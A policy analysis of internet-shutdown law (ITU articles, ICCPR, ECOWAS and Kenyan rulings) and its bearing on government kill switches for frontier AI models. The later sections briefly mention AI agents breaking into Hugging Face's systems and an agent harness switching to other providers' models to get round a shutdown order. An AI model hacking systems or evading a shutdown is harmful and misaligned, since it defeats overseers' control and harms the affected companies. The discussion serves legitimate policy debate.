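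Across all countries, Tagat and colleagues found that a history of shutdowns raised the likelihood of another by 21.1 percentage points. This suggests that the cost of one shutdown seldom deters a government from ordering another. It doesn't prove that governments find later shutdowns easier, because the causes of a shutdown often persist.

Richer countries have fewer shutdowns. In the same data, average GDP per person was about $23,300 in countries with no shutdown and $7,500 in those with at least one. One possible reason, based on Deloitte's figures, is that a shutdown costs a highly connected economy a larger share of its GDP. But rich countries also tend to have stronger courts and more internet providers, and either could explain the difference. Saudi Arabia is rich, but it still blocked internet calls and messaging on several apps in 2016.

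The Saudi block also fits the theory poorly because money was the reason for it. Local news reports said that free calls were costing the telecoms companies revenue. Morocco's regulator blocked internet calls the same year, saying they didn't meet its legal requirements. West estimates that the Saudi block cost $465 million and the Moroccan one $320 million. Even if his figures are several times too high, the Saudi government was apparently willing to impose a loss on everyone else to protect a few companies.

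Telecoms companies usually lose money in shutdowns, and they have better figures on their losses than most. In Kashmir they lost about $480,000 to $600,000 a day, according to the local chamber of commerce. *The Economic Impact of Disruptions on Internet Connectivity*, from Airtel, one of India's largest operators, repeats an industry estimate of 20 million rupees an hour for each area affected, or roughly $5 million a day. The two figures can't both describe a typical shutdown, and the industry has an interest in a high number. Whatever the loss, few operators can refuse a shutdown order because it is expensive.

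The person who orders a shutdown rarely pays much of the cost. In May 2016 a judge in the Brazilian state of Sergipe blocked about 100 million people from using WhatsApp for a day, after a dispute over data from a handful of users. West estimates the loss at $39 million, none of which the court paid. If Miner is right that Indian governments target their opponents with shutdowns, much of the cost there falls on people whose votes the government doesn't expect to get.

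Even a government that cares only about its own revenue may find a shutdown affordable. In the worked example, the loss of $174 million is less than 0.2% of a year's GDP. If the state collects 15% of GDP in tax, its share of the loss is about $26 million. That is a small loss for a president who thinks a protest could remove him from office, and he can reduce it further by keeping the banks and ministries online.

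## International law on stopping telecommunications

Cost rarely stops a government from ordering a shutdown, so people who lose service have often turned to the law. International law seems to contradict itself on shutdowns. Telecommunications law lets a state stop messages and suspend services largely as it sees fit, while human rights law allows restrictions on communication only under strict conditions.

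### The right to cut off

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that coordinates phone networks, radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Nearly every country is a party to its constitution. Article 33 recognises the public's right to use the international service, but the next three articles severely limit that right.

Under Article 34, a state may cut off private telecommunications that "may appear dangerous to the security of the State" or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. The state must follow its own national law, but the danger need only appear to exist. If it stops a private telegram, it must notify the office that sent it, unless giving notice also seems dangerous. The article requires no notice for other private messages, which are now nearly all of them.

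Article 35 lets a state suspend international telecommunication service entirely, or only for certain routes or kinds of traffic. The only condition is that the state immediately notify the other member states through the ITU's secretary-general. It doesn't have to notify the people who lose service. Under Article 36, states "accept no responsibility towards users", particularly for damages.

These provisions descend from nineteenth-century telegraph conventions, which dealt mainly with relations between states. If one country closes its end of a line, the operator at the other end needs to know. Disputes about the articles are also between states, which can negotiate or go to arbitration.

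A modern blackout could breach Article 40, which requires international services to give "absolute priority" to communications concerning safety of life. Services can't do that if a government has disconnected every phone, as Iran nearly did in January 2026. The government could argue that a suspended service has no traffic to prioritise, but that reading would make the duty worthless when people most need it.

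### The right to seek and receive

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". The right applies across borders and to any medium a person chooses. Restrictions must be "provided by law" and "necessary" to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.

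Judges usually apply this as a three-part test. Media Rights Agenda's *ECOWAS Court Declares Internet Access a Right, Awards Journalist N10 Million* describes a typical version, in which a restriction must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be shown to be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The permitted aims are close to the ITU's list. The main difference is that the ITU Constitution allows restrictions based on the appearance of danger, whereas the covenant requires the government to show that it needed the restriction.

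The two treaties conflict less than they seem to, because the ITU articles reserve a right that a state never has to use. A government that cuts service only when the covenant allows it, and then notifies the other ITU members, complies with both. Article 35 covers a state's duties to other states whose calls no longer get through and doesn't address its duties to its own citizens.

A government could reply that the ITU Constitution is the more specialised treaty and should prevail on its own subject. Article 36 gives this argument some support, because it disclaims responsibility to people whose rights a state has violated, while the covenant requires an effective remedy for them. But judges can limit Article 36 to claims about poor or missing service under the ITU rules. West Africa's regional court has ordered a state to pay compensation for a shutdown without mentioning the ITU Constitution.

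Myanmar has never joined the covenant, and China has signed but not ratified it. Parties can suspend Article 19 during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires.

### Resolutions and commitments since 2016

The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, addressed shutdowns in 2016 in resolution 32/13, which is not binding. The council condemned "measures to intentionally prevent or disrupt access to or dissemination of information online", as quoted by Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre. The condemnation covers only measures that violate human rights law, so a government that considers its own shutdowns lawful can support the text and keep ordering them. Resolution 47/16 of 2021, also non-binding, named internet shutdowns explicitly and asked the UN human rights office to study them, but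 kept the same qualification.

The office's report of May 2022 isn't binding either, but it is much more precise. It concluded that governments should never impose blanket shutdowns. A narrower shutdown should rest on a clear, public law, go no further than necessary, and have advance approval from a court or another independent body. The government should also announce it beforehand and give people a way to seek redress. California's phone-service law comes fairly close to this standard, while India's rules don't require independent approval.

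In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which states promised to "refrain from Internet shutdowns and measures targeting Internet access". The promise has no exception for shutdowns that a government considers lawful, but it is a political commitment that no court can enforce.

Africa's main instrument comes from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which supervises the African Charter. The charter binds states that ratified it, while the commission's resolutions are influential but non-binding interpretations of it. In March 2024 the commission called on states not to interrupt telecommunications or block platforms before, during or after elections, according to Media Rights Agenda's *ACHPR Calls on African States to Refrain from Shutting Down the Internet*.

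Wanyama (2025), writing for CIPESA, an African digital-policy group, reports that disruptions rose sharply that same year and continued in 2025, and asks whether the resolution can help reduce them. Uganda imposed an election shutdown in January 2026. According to ERC Africa (2026), the commission adopted another resolution on elections, number 655, on 9 March 2026. The new resolution repeats the call to respect internet freedom and, CIPESA reports, expresses concern about rights violations during the 2025 elections in Tanzania and Cameroon and disruptions during Guinea-Bissau's elections that year.

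### The West African court

The court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) hears human rights complaints against member states and issues binding judgments. Its first shutdown case came from Togo, where protesters demanded presidential term limits in August 2017. The government cut internet access from 5 to 10 September and again from 19 to 21 September, according to Digital Watch's *ECOWAS*. Seven organisations and a journalist sued over the shutdowns.

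In *Amnesty International Togo v The Togolese Republic* (2020), heard by the ECOWAS Court, Togo didn't deny the shutdown. It argued that hate speech and incitement were spreading online and that it feared a civil war. The judges accepted that such a danger can justify restricting rights, but they ruled against Togo because it hadn't identified any law that authorised the shutdown.

The judges first had to decide whether the case involved a right. They reasoned that internet access is not strictly a fundamental right, but that it is a "derivative right" needing the same legal protection because it gives people a platform for exercising freedom of expression. They awarded each applicant 2 million CFA francs (about €3,000), or roughly €24,000 in total, and told Togo to prevent a repeat and to pass laws protecting free expression. The applicants had estimated the damage to Togo's economy at $1.8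 million.

The judges ruled against the shutdown because no law authorized it, so they never considered whether it was necessary or proportionate. Togo could therefore get around the ruling by passing a shutdown law. The applicants said Togo was already drafting one and asked the court to declare it an undue restriction, but the judges refused.

Nigeria lost for the same reason in *SERAP & Ors. v Federal Republic of Nigeria (2022)*. It had suspended Twitter in June 2021 after the company flagged a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. The government argued that a separatist leader was using the platform to promote violence and that the country's sovereignty was at stake. According to Chima, the judges held that access to Twitter was also a derivative right and that Nigeria had cited no law or court order for the suspension.

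In its final judgment of 14 July 2022, the court ordered Nigeria to lift its Twitter ban, which the government had already lifted in January (Access Now, 2022). The judges also ordered it not to repeat the ban, but they refused the claim for 500 million naira in damages because nobody had proved a loss. An earlier interim order did more for users. In June 2021, when the ban was new and the attorney general was threatening to prosecute people who evaded it, the court ordered the government not to punish anyone for using Twitter (CPJ, *West Africa court orders Nigeria to refrain from sanctioning media*, 2021), but the block stayed in place.

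The court also ruled against Guinea over its shutdowns in 2020, after the applicants sought a default judgment, according to Media Defence's *ECOWAS Court condemns internet shutdown in Guinea*. Senegal cut mobile internet in June and July 2023, during unrest over the conviction and arrest of the opposition leader Ousmane Sonko. It put up a stronger defence than Guinea, since it could cite its Electronic Communications Code.

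Because of that defence, the judges had to examine what a shutdown law must contain. Olatayo's *A Review of L'Association des Utilisateurs des Technologies de l'Information* explains that general powers over public order weren't enough. On her reading of the May 2025 judgment, the law has to specify when officials may suspend service, how far they may go, and who supervises them. Senegal also hadn't shown that it had considered narrower measures, such as removing particular posts or restricting particular accounts. The judgment closes much of the gap that the Togo ruling left.

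The judges also found that the shutdown had violated an IT consultant's right to work, because he needed a connection to serve his clients. They dismissed the complaint about freedom of assembly because the applicants hadn't explained how the shutdown had affected any actual or planned protest.

### Compliance

On 26 June 2025, just over five years after the Togo ruling, new protests broke out and Togo blocked Facebook, Telegram and Signal on at least three networks, according to Xynou and Yachmeneva's *Togo blocked Facebook, Telegram, Signal, YouTube, and DuckDuckGo amid protests* (2025). Media Rights Agenda reported that people still needed VPNs to reach the blocked platforms on 17 July (*MRA, KeepItOn Coalition Urge Togolese Authorities to Uphold Human Rights*, 2025).

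The Media Foundation for West Africa's *Togo internet disruptions amid post-protest repression* says that these disruptions flouted the 2020 judgment, which is probably right. Togo could have argued that it now had a suitable law, but it had made no official statement about the disruptions. Togo's blocking of messaging apps during the February 2020 presidential election came four months before the ruling, so it was not a breach, though campaigners sometimes list it as one.

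The ECOWAS Court can't force a state to obey, and its president, Ricardo Gonçalves, has often said so. He put compliance with its judgments at 22% in 2025 (Olayemi, *ECOWAS Court seeks regional cooperation to enforce judgments*) and later at about 30% (APA News, *ECOWAS Court urges member states to enforce court's judgments*). In February 2026 he said that 80% of judgments remained unenforced (TheNigeriaLawyer). These figures are too rough to show a trend, and they cover all the court's cases. Compliance with shutdown rulings may be below average, since a government can pay a small award and still keep its power to order shutdowns.

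### Overbroad blocking in Europe

In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights considered how blocking a website can harm people who have nothing to do with the dispute. In 2009 a Turkish court ordered a block on a website that allegedly insulted the memory of Atatürk, the country's founder. The site was hosted on Google Sites, and the telecoms authority said it could block the site only by blocking the whole service, so the court extended the order. Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to his own academic site.

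The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10 of the European Convention, which sets much the same test as Article 19. The Turkish court hadn't looked for a narrower method or weighed the effect on other users, and Turkish law didn't require it to. The telecoms authority may have been right that it had no narrower method, but on the European court's reasoning, such a technical limitation doesn't excuse a government from asking whether the block is worth its collateral damage.

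### What the law has changed

Access Now's annual count of shutdowns has more than tripled since 2016, the year of the first Human Rights Council resolution. Better monitoring explains some of the increase. But if the resolutions strongly deterred shutdowns, the effect should be visible by now, at least in countries that had voted for them or lost in court, and Togo's record suggests it is not.

The law has done more for litigants. A campaign group in West Africa can now sue over a shutdown without proving that internet access is a right, and the government has to produce a specific law and evidence that it considered alternatives. National judges can borrow this reasoning and act sooner. The ECOWAS Court took two years and nine months to rule on Togo's first shutdown and nearly two years to rule on Senegal's. Sudanese judges ordered customers reconnected during a shutdown, based on ordinary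 phone contracts. The ECOWAS Court could provide relief sooner through interim orders like the one in Nigeria's case, if it used them to restore service as well as to protect users from prosecution.

### Whether the right covers AI models

No international court appears to have decided whether an order to switch off an AI model, such as the June 2026 order against Anthropic, restricts the same right.

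The wording of Article 19 favours the users because it protects seeking and receiving information without requiring the source to be a person. Someone who asks a model about a medicine and reads the answer is doing both. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in a 2011 interpretation that restrictions on search engines must pass the Article 19 test. The ECOWAS Court protected Twitter as "one of the vehicles provided by modern technologies" for free speech, and its reasoning also supports the users, since people use models to draft, translate and publish. A programmer who relied on Fable 5 could also cite the Senegal ruling on the right to work, though the consultant in that case had lost his whole connection rather than one of several tools.

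However, Twitter carries messages between people, while a model generates its own answers. If nobody is expressing anything, a shutdown looks more like the recall of a faulty product. A derivative right could also be too broad, because printers and electricity help people express themselves too, and few would call every power cut a restriction on speech. Much of what models do also isn't communication. Stopping an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers is closer to stopping a burglary than to restricting speech.

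The users' argument is weak for agents that act on other computers. It is stronger for ordinary questions and answers, since a reader's interest in information doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. An order to stop all inference on a general-purpose model would end both uses, so it would probably engage Article 19, and the government would have to justify it.

A short order to shut down one AI model after a documented attack could pass the test more easily than almost any internet shutdown, because people who lose the model keep their phones, the web and other models. The June order would have had more trouble because it was secret, had a disputed legal basis and, like the Turkish block, cut off people it wasn't aimed at.

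Even so, Fable's users would have had almost nowhere to bring a claim under the covenant. The United States ratified it with a declaration that people can't enforce its main provisions directly in American courts, and it hasn't accepted the procedure for individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee. The covenant also requires each state to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", which the US government has long read as excluding people abroad. An order under the proposed British clause would be easier to challenge, because the European Convention binds Britain and British residents can take a case to the court that decided *Yıldırım*.

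## Which legal limits on shutdown powers have held

International courts usually rule years after a shutdown, so people who are cut off depend mainly on limits in national law. The table compares those limits across nine cases. S. 3480 never became law and H.R. 9917 hasn't so far, so neither bill has been tested in practice.

| Case | Who orders | Trigger | Outside approval first | Expiry | Publication | Review | What happened |
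|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | "State competent authorities" | Disaster, mobilisation or any national security case | None | None | None | No judge; operators can claim compensation | National cut of about five days; a court annulled the fines |
| India, 2024 rules | Home secretary | Public emergency or public safety | None | 15 days, renewable | Required | Committee of officials within five days; courts | 65 shutdowns in 2025; dispute over missing orders in Delhi |
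| Myanmar, 2021 | Communications ministry | Undefined "emergency situation" | None | None | None | None | Soldiers cut service first; 72 nights of coordinated cuts followed |
| Sudan, 2021 | Army chief and telecoms regulator | National security | None | None known | None known | Ordinary courts | Operators defied a court for nine days; mobile data off for 25 |
| BART, 2011 | Railway managers | None in writing | None | None | None | None in advance | Three-hour cut; a policy and a state law followed |
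| SOP 303 | State advisers or DHS request; a DHS office checks | Secret | None known | Secret | Withheld | Unknown | Outsiders can't check any use |
| S. 3480 (bill) | President declares; DHS official orders | Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | None | 30 days; Congress votes on long extensions | Notice to Congress | Small role for courts | Never became law |
| June 2026 directive | Commerce secretary | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | None | None | None | No ruling before it ended | Two models offline worldwide; a deal ended the order after 18 days |
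| H.R. 9917 (bill) | Homeland security secretary | One of four kinds of incident | None | None | Notice to users; report to Congress, no deadline | Secretary, then D.C. Circuit | In committee |

### Triggers and lawful authority

None of the nine is known to require a judge's approval first, so the trigger is the main limit on the initial order. Triggers have not restrained officials much. Indian states stretched "public safety" to cover exams, and Lutnick stretched a narrower trigger, foreign military intelligence, to cover nearly every foreigner. In both countries, the official who wanted the shutdown also decided whether the facts met the trigger.

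A trigger can also be too narrow for its purpose. The Tom's Hardware article *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that a repeat of the Hugging Face breach wouldn't appear to trigger H.R. 9917, so officials would probably turn to a broader law.

Rules on who may order a shutdown have held up better in court, because judges can apply them without having to decide whether officials were right about a threat. Zimbabwe's High Court ruled in January 2019 that the state security minister had no power to order a shutdown under the country's interception law, according to CIPESA's *Mozambique's Internet Shutdown Case* (2026). In July 2026 Mozambique's Constitutional Council struck down 18 provisions of a telecoms decree that had given the regulator broad powers over traffic, including the power to use its own technology inside operators' networks without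 their consent. The Council held that only parliament could create powers that restrict fundamental rights in this way.

The Mozambican case didn't arise from a recent shutdown, so the judges could strike down the powers without having to order anyone to restore service. Parliament could still enact similar powers by statute, but only openly and within the constitution.

### Kenya's injunction and Kenya's statute

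On 14 May 2025 a Kenyan judge, Bahati Mwamuye, barred the government, the communications regulator and the mobile operators Safaricom and Airtel from disrupting internet access. The order was to last until the court heard a case that seven organisations had brought over shutdowns. TechCabal's *Kenya bars Safaricom, Airtel, regulator from future internet shutdowns* (2025) reports that he also ordered that documents on earlier disruptions be preserved.

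Six weeks later, on 25 June, protesters marked the anniversary of demonstrations in which more than 60 people had died. The regulator banned live coverage, and Telegram stopped working for many users. *Kenya blocked Telegram amid anti-government protests* (Yachmeneva and Xynou, 2025) found a block on at least three networks from 2:50 p.m. The block ended the same day and seems to have affected only Telegram's web version. It was therefore milder than HapaKenya's *Telegram is being blocked in Kenya in contravention of court orders* (2025) suggested at the time.

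The #KeepItOn coalition called the block a direct violation of the injunction, according to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins #KeepItOn Coalition, 31 Other Entities to Demand Full Internet Restoration*. The coalition is probably right. The measurements can't show who ordered the block, but two of the three networks belonged to Safaricom, which the judge had named. His order should have given the company a lawful reason to refuse. A block lasting a few hours ends before most people can return to court. Kobare (2026), who reviewed Kenya's record for Global Voices that October, mentions no penalty for the block.

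The second Kenyan case concerned amendments, signed by President William Ruto in October 2025, that let a state committee order internet providers to block websites and apps. The committee could act on suspicion alone, according to ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya's Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026), a statement by the petitioners. Another judge suspended the power within weeks, Sama (2025) reported in *Government Loses Power to Block Social Media After Court Ruling*.

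On 2 July 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi struck down the committee's website-blocking power. Gichigi (2026), in *High Court strikes down State website-blocking powers in Cybercrimes Act*, quotes her as calling it "a sweeping authority to impose prior restraint". She found that the state hadn't shown that the power was necessary or the least restrictive method available. She also rejected the government's argument that the law implied a role for the courts, because Parliament had added a separate procedure with court supervision, while the committee's power had none. The news site Khusoko says that officials who want a takedown must now use the court-supervised procedure or wait for a conviction.

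The ruling helps providers because officials can no longer tell them that this law obliges them to block a site. But the technical capability to block sites remains. The June 2025 Telegram block came four months before Ruto signed the amendments, so whoever ordered it didn't need them. Kobare also reports that the government has told X to open an office in Kenya within three months or lose its approval to operate. TikTok and Meta face the same demand, and the regulator could suspend platforms that refuse.

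Requiring officials to ask a judge first only helps if they do. Judges can also approve bad shutdowns, as they did with WhatsApp in Brazil and Google Sites in Turkey. California's law guards against this better than a law that only requires a judge's signature, because it specifies what the judge must check.

### Expiry and publication

Expiry dates on shutdown orders work when officials are ready to stop anyway. Delhi's 24-hour internet shutdown in October 2026 ended on time. When officials in Manipur and in Jammu and Kashmir wanted to continue, they signed another order. Myanmar's junta kept Facebook blocked after the deadline it had set.

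In November 2024 Kenya's regulator reportedly asked operators to block Telegram during school exams, for two three-hour periods each weekday until the 22nd. Yachmeneva (2025), in *Kenya blocked Telegram during the KCSE 2024 exams*, found that the block continued on some networks until the 29th. The extra week may have been due to an operator's carelessness rather than a deliberate extension, but an expiry date that nobody enforces doesn't protect users from either.

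Long shutdowns are also becoming a larger part of the problem. *Network Shutdowns in a Connected World*, a Vodafone report published in September 2026, found that the total hours of full blackouts rose 47% from 2024 to 2025, while Access Now's count of shutdowns rose much less. An expiry date would restrain officials more if they needed somebody else's consent to renew an order. S. 3480 included this requirement for long extensions, but no government in the table has had to follow one.

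The other limits hardly work unless shutdown orders are published, although publication alone doesn't stop an order. Yachmeneva could identify the extra week in Kenya because someone had shared the regulator's letter. Several Indian states have reportedly ignored the duty to publish, but the duty is still useful because litigants can easily prove a breach.

Secrecy can also leave officials' motives in doubt. After the June 2026 order, Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department publish guidance on the threat, the steps that would fix it, and whether other companies' models had similar weaknesses. Such guidance would have helped test the claim that the department had singled out Anthropic, and it would not have revealed the jailbreak.

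### Appeals, damages and arrests

None of the nine cases is known to include an appeal that automatically pauses the order. That is sensible, because such an appeal would let a company undo an emergency shutdown in minutes by filing a form. Requiring the court to hold a hearing within two or three days would avoid that problem and still be quick enough to matter in a shutdown like Kashmir's or the one in June 2026.

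Courts have had some success in pausing a power that officials weren't yet relying on, as Kenya's High Court did in 2025. They have had less success against shutdowns already under way. India's Supreme Court left Kashmir's restrictions in place, and Sudan's operators ignored an order to restore service pending any appeal.

Damages have been too small or too late to deter shutdowns. Egypt's fines existed only on paper for seven years before a court annulled them, and Togo owed about €24,000 for its first shutdown. Legal threats against individuals seem to work faster. Sudan's mobile data began to return after a court ordered the arrest of telecoms executives, although other pressures may have contributed. India's home secretary apologised three days after a contempt notice, though he still defended the shutdown.

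Personal liability can easily fall on the wrong people, as it did in Sudan, where it fell on executives rather than the generals behind the shutdown. But a company's home courts can reach conduct that local judges can't. Ndiwalana, in *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands*, credits Norway's legal system with helping to uncover what Telenor did in Myanmar. In response to legal action, the company admitted giving the junta the call logs and location data of suspected opponents.

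### What companies can do

Vodafone (2026) says in its annual report that its licences oblige it to carry out shutdown orders that comply with local law. It says it refuses unlawful demands and interprets the rest as narrowly as the law allows. According to Vodafone's *Managing shutdowns*, a senior lawyer at the local company must check each demand, and the company asks officials to clarify or change any that look too broad.

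These checks could stop a careless order or narrow an overly broad one. They would probably have done little in Egypt in 2011, when Vodafone believed the order was lawful and obeyed it. According to the annual report, some governments can also block access without the provider's involvement, so the provider has no chance to refuse. This makes Mozambique's ruling against the regulator's equipment more important than it may seem.

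Vodafone's September report proposes a stricter test for governments. A shutdown could go ahead only if the government had a clear legal basis and strong evidence of a specific, credible threat, and could show that no milder measure was available and that the benefits outweighed the harm. The company also wants written orders, independent oversight, access to the courts, and public reports on whether each shutdown worked, which would help fill the gap in evidence about exams and drones. These proposals are sensible, but they aren't binding on any government.

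Vodafone is less open about its own part in shutdowns. Ndiwalana, writing for the company-scoring project Ranking Digital Rights, found that only three of 12 operators (MTN, Telefónica and Telenor) disclosed how many shutdown demands they had received. None of the 12 reported censorship demands made through informal channels. Vodafone has also left the Global Network Initiative, whose members accept independent reviews of how they handle government demands.

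Companies have disclosed the most about government orders when disclosure was safe. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced the June 2026 order the evening it arrived and said it disagreed. Questions from Congress and a customer's lawsuit followed within two weeks. Telenor stopped publishing directives from Myanmar's junta because it feared for its staff.

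### What the record leaves out

Access Now and the Internet Society count shutdowns that took place, but they can't count the occasions when officials had the power to order one and didn't. Access Now found shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, which leaves roughly 140 with none on record. Many of those presumably have some emergency power over telecoms. In the United States, no president appears to have used section 706 against the internet. A sample of only shutdowns therefore overstates how often governments abuse such powers.

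Successful limits are hard to see for the same reason. If a Californian police chief drops a plan for a shutdown because it would mean going before a judge, nothing appears in the network data. IHRB's *Security vs Access* (2015), a study by a business and human-rights institute, describes how Telenor Pakistan tried to reduce the frequency and scope of shutdowns by talking to the government. No tracker could count the shutdowns that such talks prevented. Judging legal limits and operators by recorded shutdowns therefore probably underrates both.

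Some recorded events may not be shutdowns. Kobare blames the authorities for Kenya's seven-hour outage during the June 2024 protests. The Internet Society's *The Kenya June 25, 2024 Internet Disruption* (2025) points out that Uganda, Burundi, Rwanda and Tanzania also lost service, which suggests damage to a shared cable. In a later audit, the organisation nevertheless considered a deliberate shutdown likely.

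Most of the cases come from countries where courts have little control over officials or soldiers. Armed conflict accounted for 40% of shutdowns in 2025, and these conflict-related shutdowns occurred in 14 countries, according to The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. They are poor evidence of how an expiry clause would work in a country at peace. But weak courts don't explain every failure. India's Supreme Court can summon the country's most senior officials, yet it let Kashmir's restrictions continue for more than a year after its ruling. Kenya's High Court could strike down a statute, but its injunction didn't keep Telegram's website available for even one afternoon.

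## Where the comparison with frontier AI holds and where it fails

Some critics oppose H.R. 9917 for much the same reasons people opposed the internet kill switch of 2010. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), published four days after the bill, attributes the earlier effort's failure partly to fears that government control of the internet would threaten speech and create a single point of failure. The article's main source, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls a mandatory kill switch over any communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused".

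The argument seems to need four premises:

- Officials will misuse a power to disable an important information system.
- The power will rarely help in the emergencies that are supposed to justify it. Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill quickly against a cyber intrusion.
- A legal duty to maintain a kill switch makes systems less safe, because it creates a single point of failure and because companies will meet the government's minimum standard and stop there.
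- A frontier model is enough like the internet for these worries to carry over.

The record of internet shutdowns supports the premise about misuse fairly well but has little to do with minimum standards. *Reason* uses commercial drones to illustrate the burden of safety rules, arguing that years of approvals and paperwork held back American companies while China came to dominate the market. That comparison is weak because H.R. 9917 doesn't require anyone to get approval before releasing a model. The article also mostly assumes that AI is like the internet, which is the premise that needs the most support.

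### What the order stops

A government that cuts off a network to prevent a riot disconnects everybody in order to stop a few people, and the network is harmless. But if an AI agent is breaking into a company's computers, the government would be shutting down the system that is doing the damage.

In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) compares his bill to recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. The comparison doesn't require an AI system to have bad intentions, and Lieu says that OpenAI's agents had none when they broke into Hugging Face. Gary McGraw, a security researcher, blames the breach on a test environment that was "very badly engineered", according to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026). He may well be right, but a car with badly engineered brakes also has to be recalled.

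Recall laws also include procedures that H.R. 9917 lacks. Before the US Food and Drug Administration orders a company to stop distributing dangerous food, it must give the company a chance to act voluntarily. If it issues the order, it must offer a hearing within two days. Lieu could copy these procedures if he wants to treat frontier models like food.

The sponsors of the 2010 internet bill also defended it by pointing to its purpose. In a joint statement on 1 February 2011, they said Mubarak's actions were "clearly designed to limit internal criticisms" of his government, as eWeek reported. They probably sincerely wanted something different, but their intentions would not bind a later president. This defence is stronger for AI shutdown authority because the target of the shutdown is different, as well as the motive.

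That difference mostly disappears when the danger comes from a model's users. In June 2026 officials worried that people would misuse Fable 5, so they cut off every user to stop a few, as a network shutdown does. Nobody claimed that the model had acted on its own.

An official might also want to stop a model because of what it tells people, for instance about a candidate before an election. H.R. 9917's triggers, read in good faith, don't cover unwelcome answers. But an official could claim that the model was pursuing a goal its developer hadn't intended, and a court might not reject that claim until after the election.

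### Substitutes for users and for agents

An order against one AI model is closer to Brazil's one-day block of WhatsApp than to a national internet blackout, because users can switch to other models. Most Egyptians who lost the internet in January 2011 had no other way to get online, whereas Anthropic's customers in June 2026 still had its other models and those of its competitors. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says that if he lost access to OpenAI he could switch to Anthropic, then to Amazon, Google or xAI, and finally to a Chinese model.

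This makes the order easier to defend but less effective, because an AI agent can switch models too. An agent consists of a model and a "harness", a program that gives the model its memory, tools and instructions. Nguyen says a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet. If one company stops its model, the harness can send the next request to another company's model. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work.

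In practice an order could achieve more than that. The harness would need a working account with the second company, which could close the account once someone alerted it. And if the agent was dangerous because one model was exceptionally good at hacking, a weaker replacement might not be able to continue the attack. Nguyen's argument is much stronger when the order is meant to stop an agent from doing something that dozens of models can do.

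Users may find it harder to switch models as they build more on particular ones. Gary Barlet of Illumio, a security company, says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that suddenly losing a model could disrupt a firm's workflows overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that large companies can afford to invest in a range of models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the possibility of critical services failing.

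The June order is only weak evidence about dependence. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, but that figure measures access, not dependence. The executives who protested said defenders had lost the best models, but defenders still had others. A better measure would be how many hospitals, banks and small firms couldn't move to another model within a day.

The substitutes could also become unavailable at the same time. Amazon's chief executive had told officials that he was worried about all the leading models, and if the government had acted on that warning in full, Anthropic's customers would have had far fewer alternatives. An order covering every frontier model would be closer to a national internet shutdown, and the comparison will become closer as more services rely on those models.

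A shutdown order may even last longer when people have substitutes. Among internet shutdowns, platform blocks are the ones that tend to last for years, presumably because people adapt to them. Officials who shut down one of several AI models may feel little pressure to restore it.

### Hosted models and open weights

The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that AI systems have no single physical switch because they run in data centres all over the world, with backups. But operators control hosted models through software, so they can shut them down without visiting each building. Anthropic took two offline within hours. Egypt's government had to get several companies to act and could cut off only its own country, while Lutnick's letter to one company stopped service for users everywhere.

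Ted Lieu said on 6 August that his bill, as written, wouldn't affect open-weight models (Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change whatever they want in such a model once a company releases it. He didn't rule out adding them to an alert system later. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI also runs on phones and laptops, and that officials would have to find all of it before they could shut it down.

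An attacker who expects a shutdown can therefore choose an open-weight model from the start. Thierer also warns that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, so new duties could put American developers at a disadvantage. By August, officials and AI companies were arguing about whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which were quickly catching up with American ones.

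Shutdown authority could still be useful if the most capable models are hosted and open-weight models take some months to match them. Stopping a hosted model would then give defenders those months to repair the flaws it could exploit. The benefit shrinks as the gap narrows, and a law that doesn't cover open-weight models will need revisiting if they become as capable as hosted ones.

Governments could reach more copies of a model through the chips that run it. In one paper, researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI, suggested giving AI chips a digital licence that a regulator could renew or revoke (HotHardware, *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*). In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that wouldn't run without authorisation (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster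 strikes*). Such a switch could stop a model on those chips even if its weights were public.

It would also be much more like an internet kill switch. One data centre's chips can serve thousands of unrelated customers. HotHardware notes that hackers would want to attack the mechanism and that some governments might use it to stop projects they dislike. An order against data centres or chips affects more people unconnected to the danger than an order against a single model, so the history of internet shutdowns is a better guide to its effects.

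### Speed and reversal

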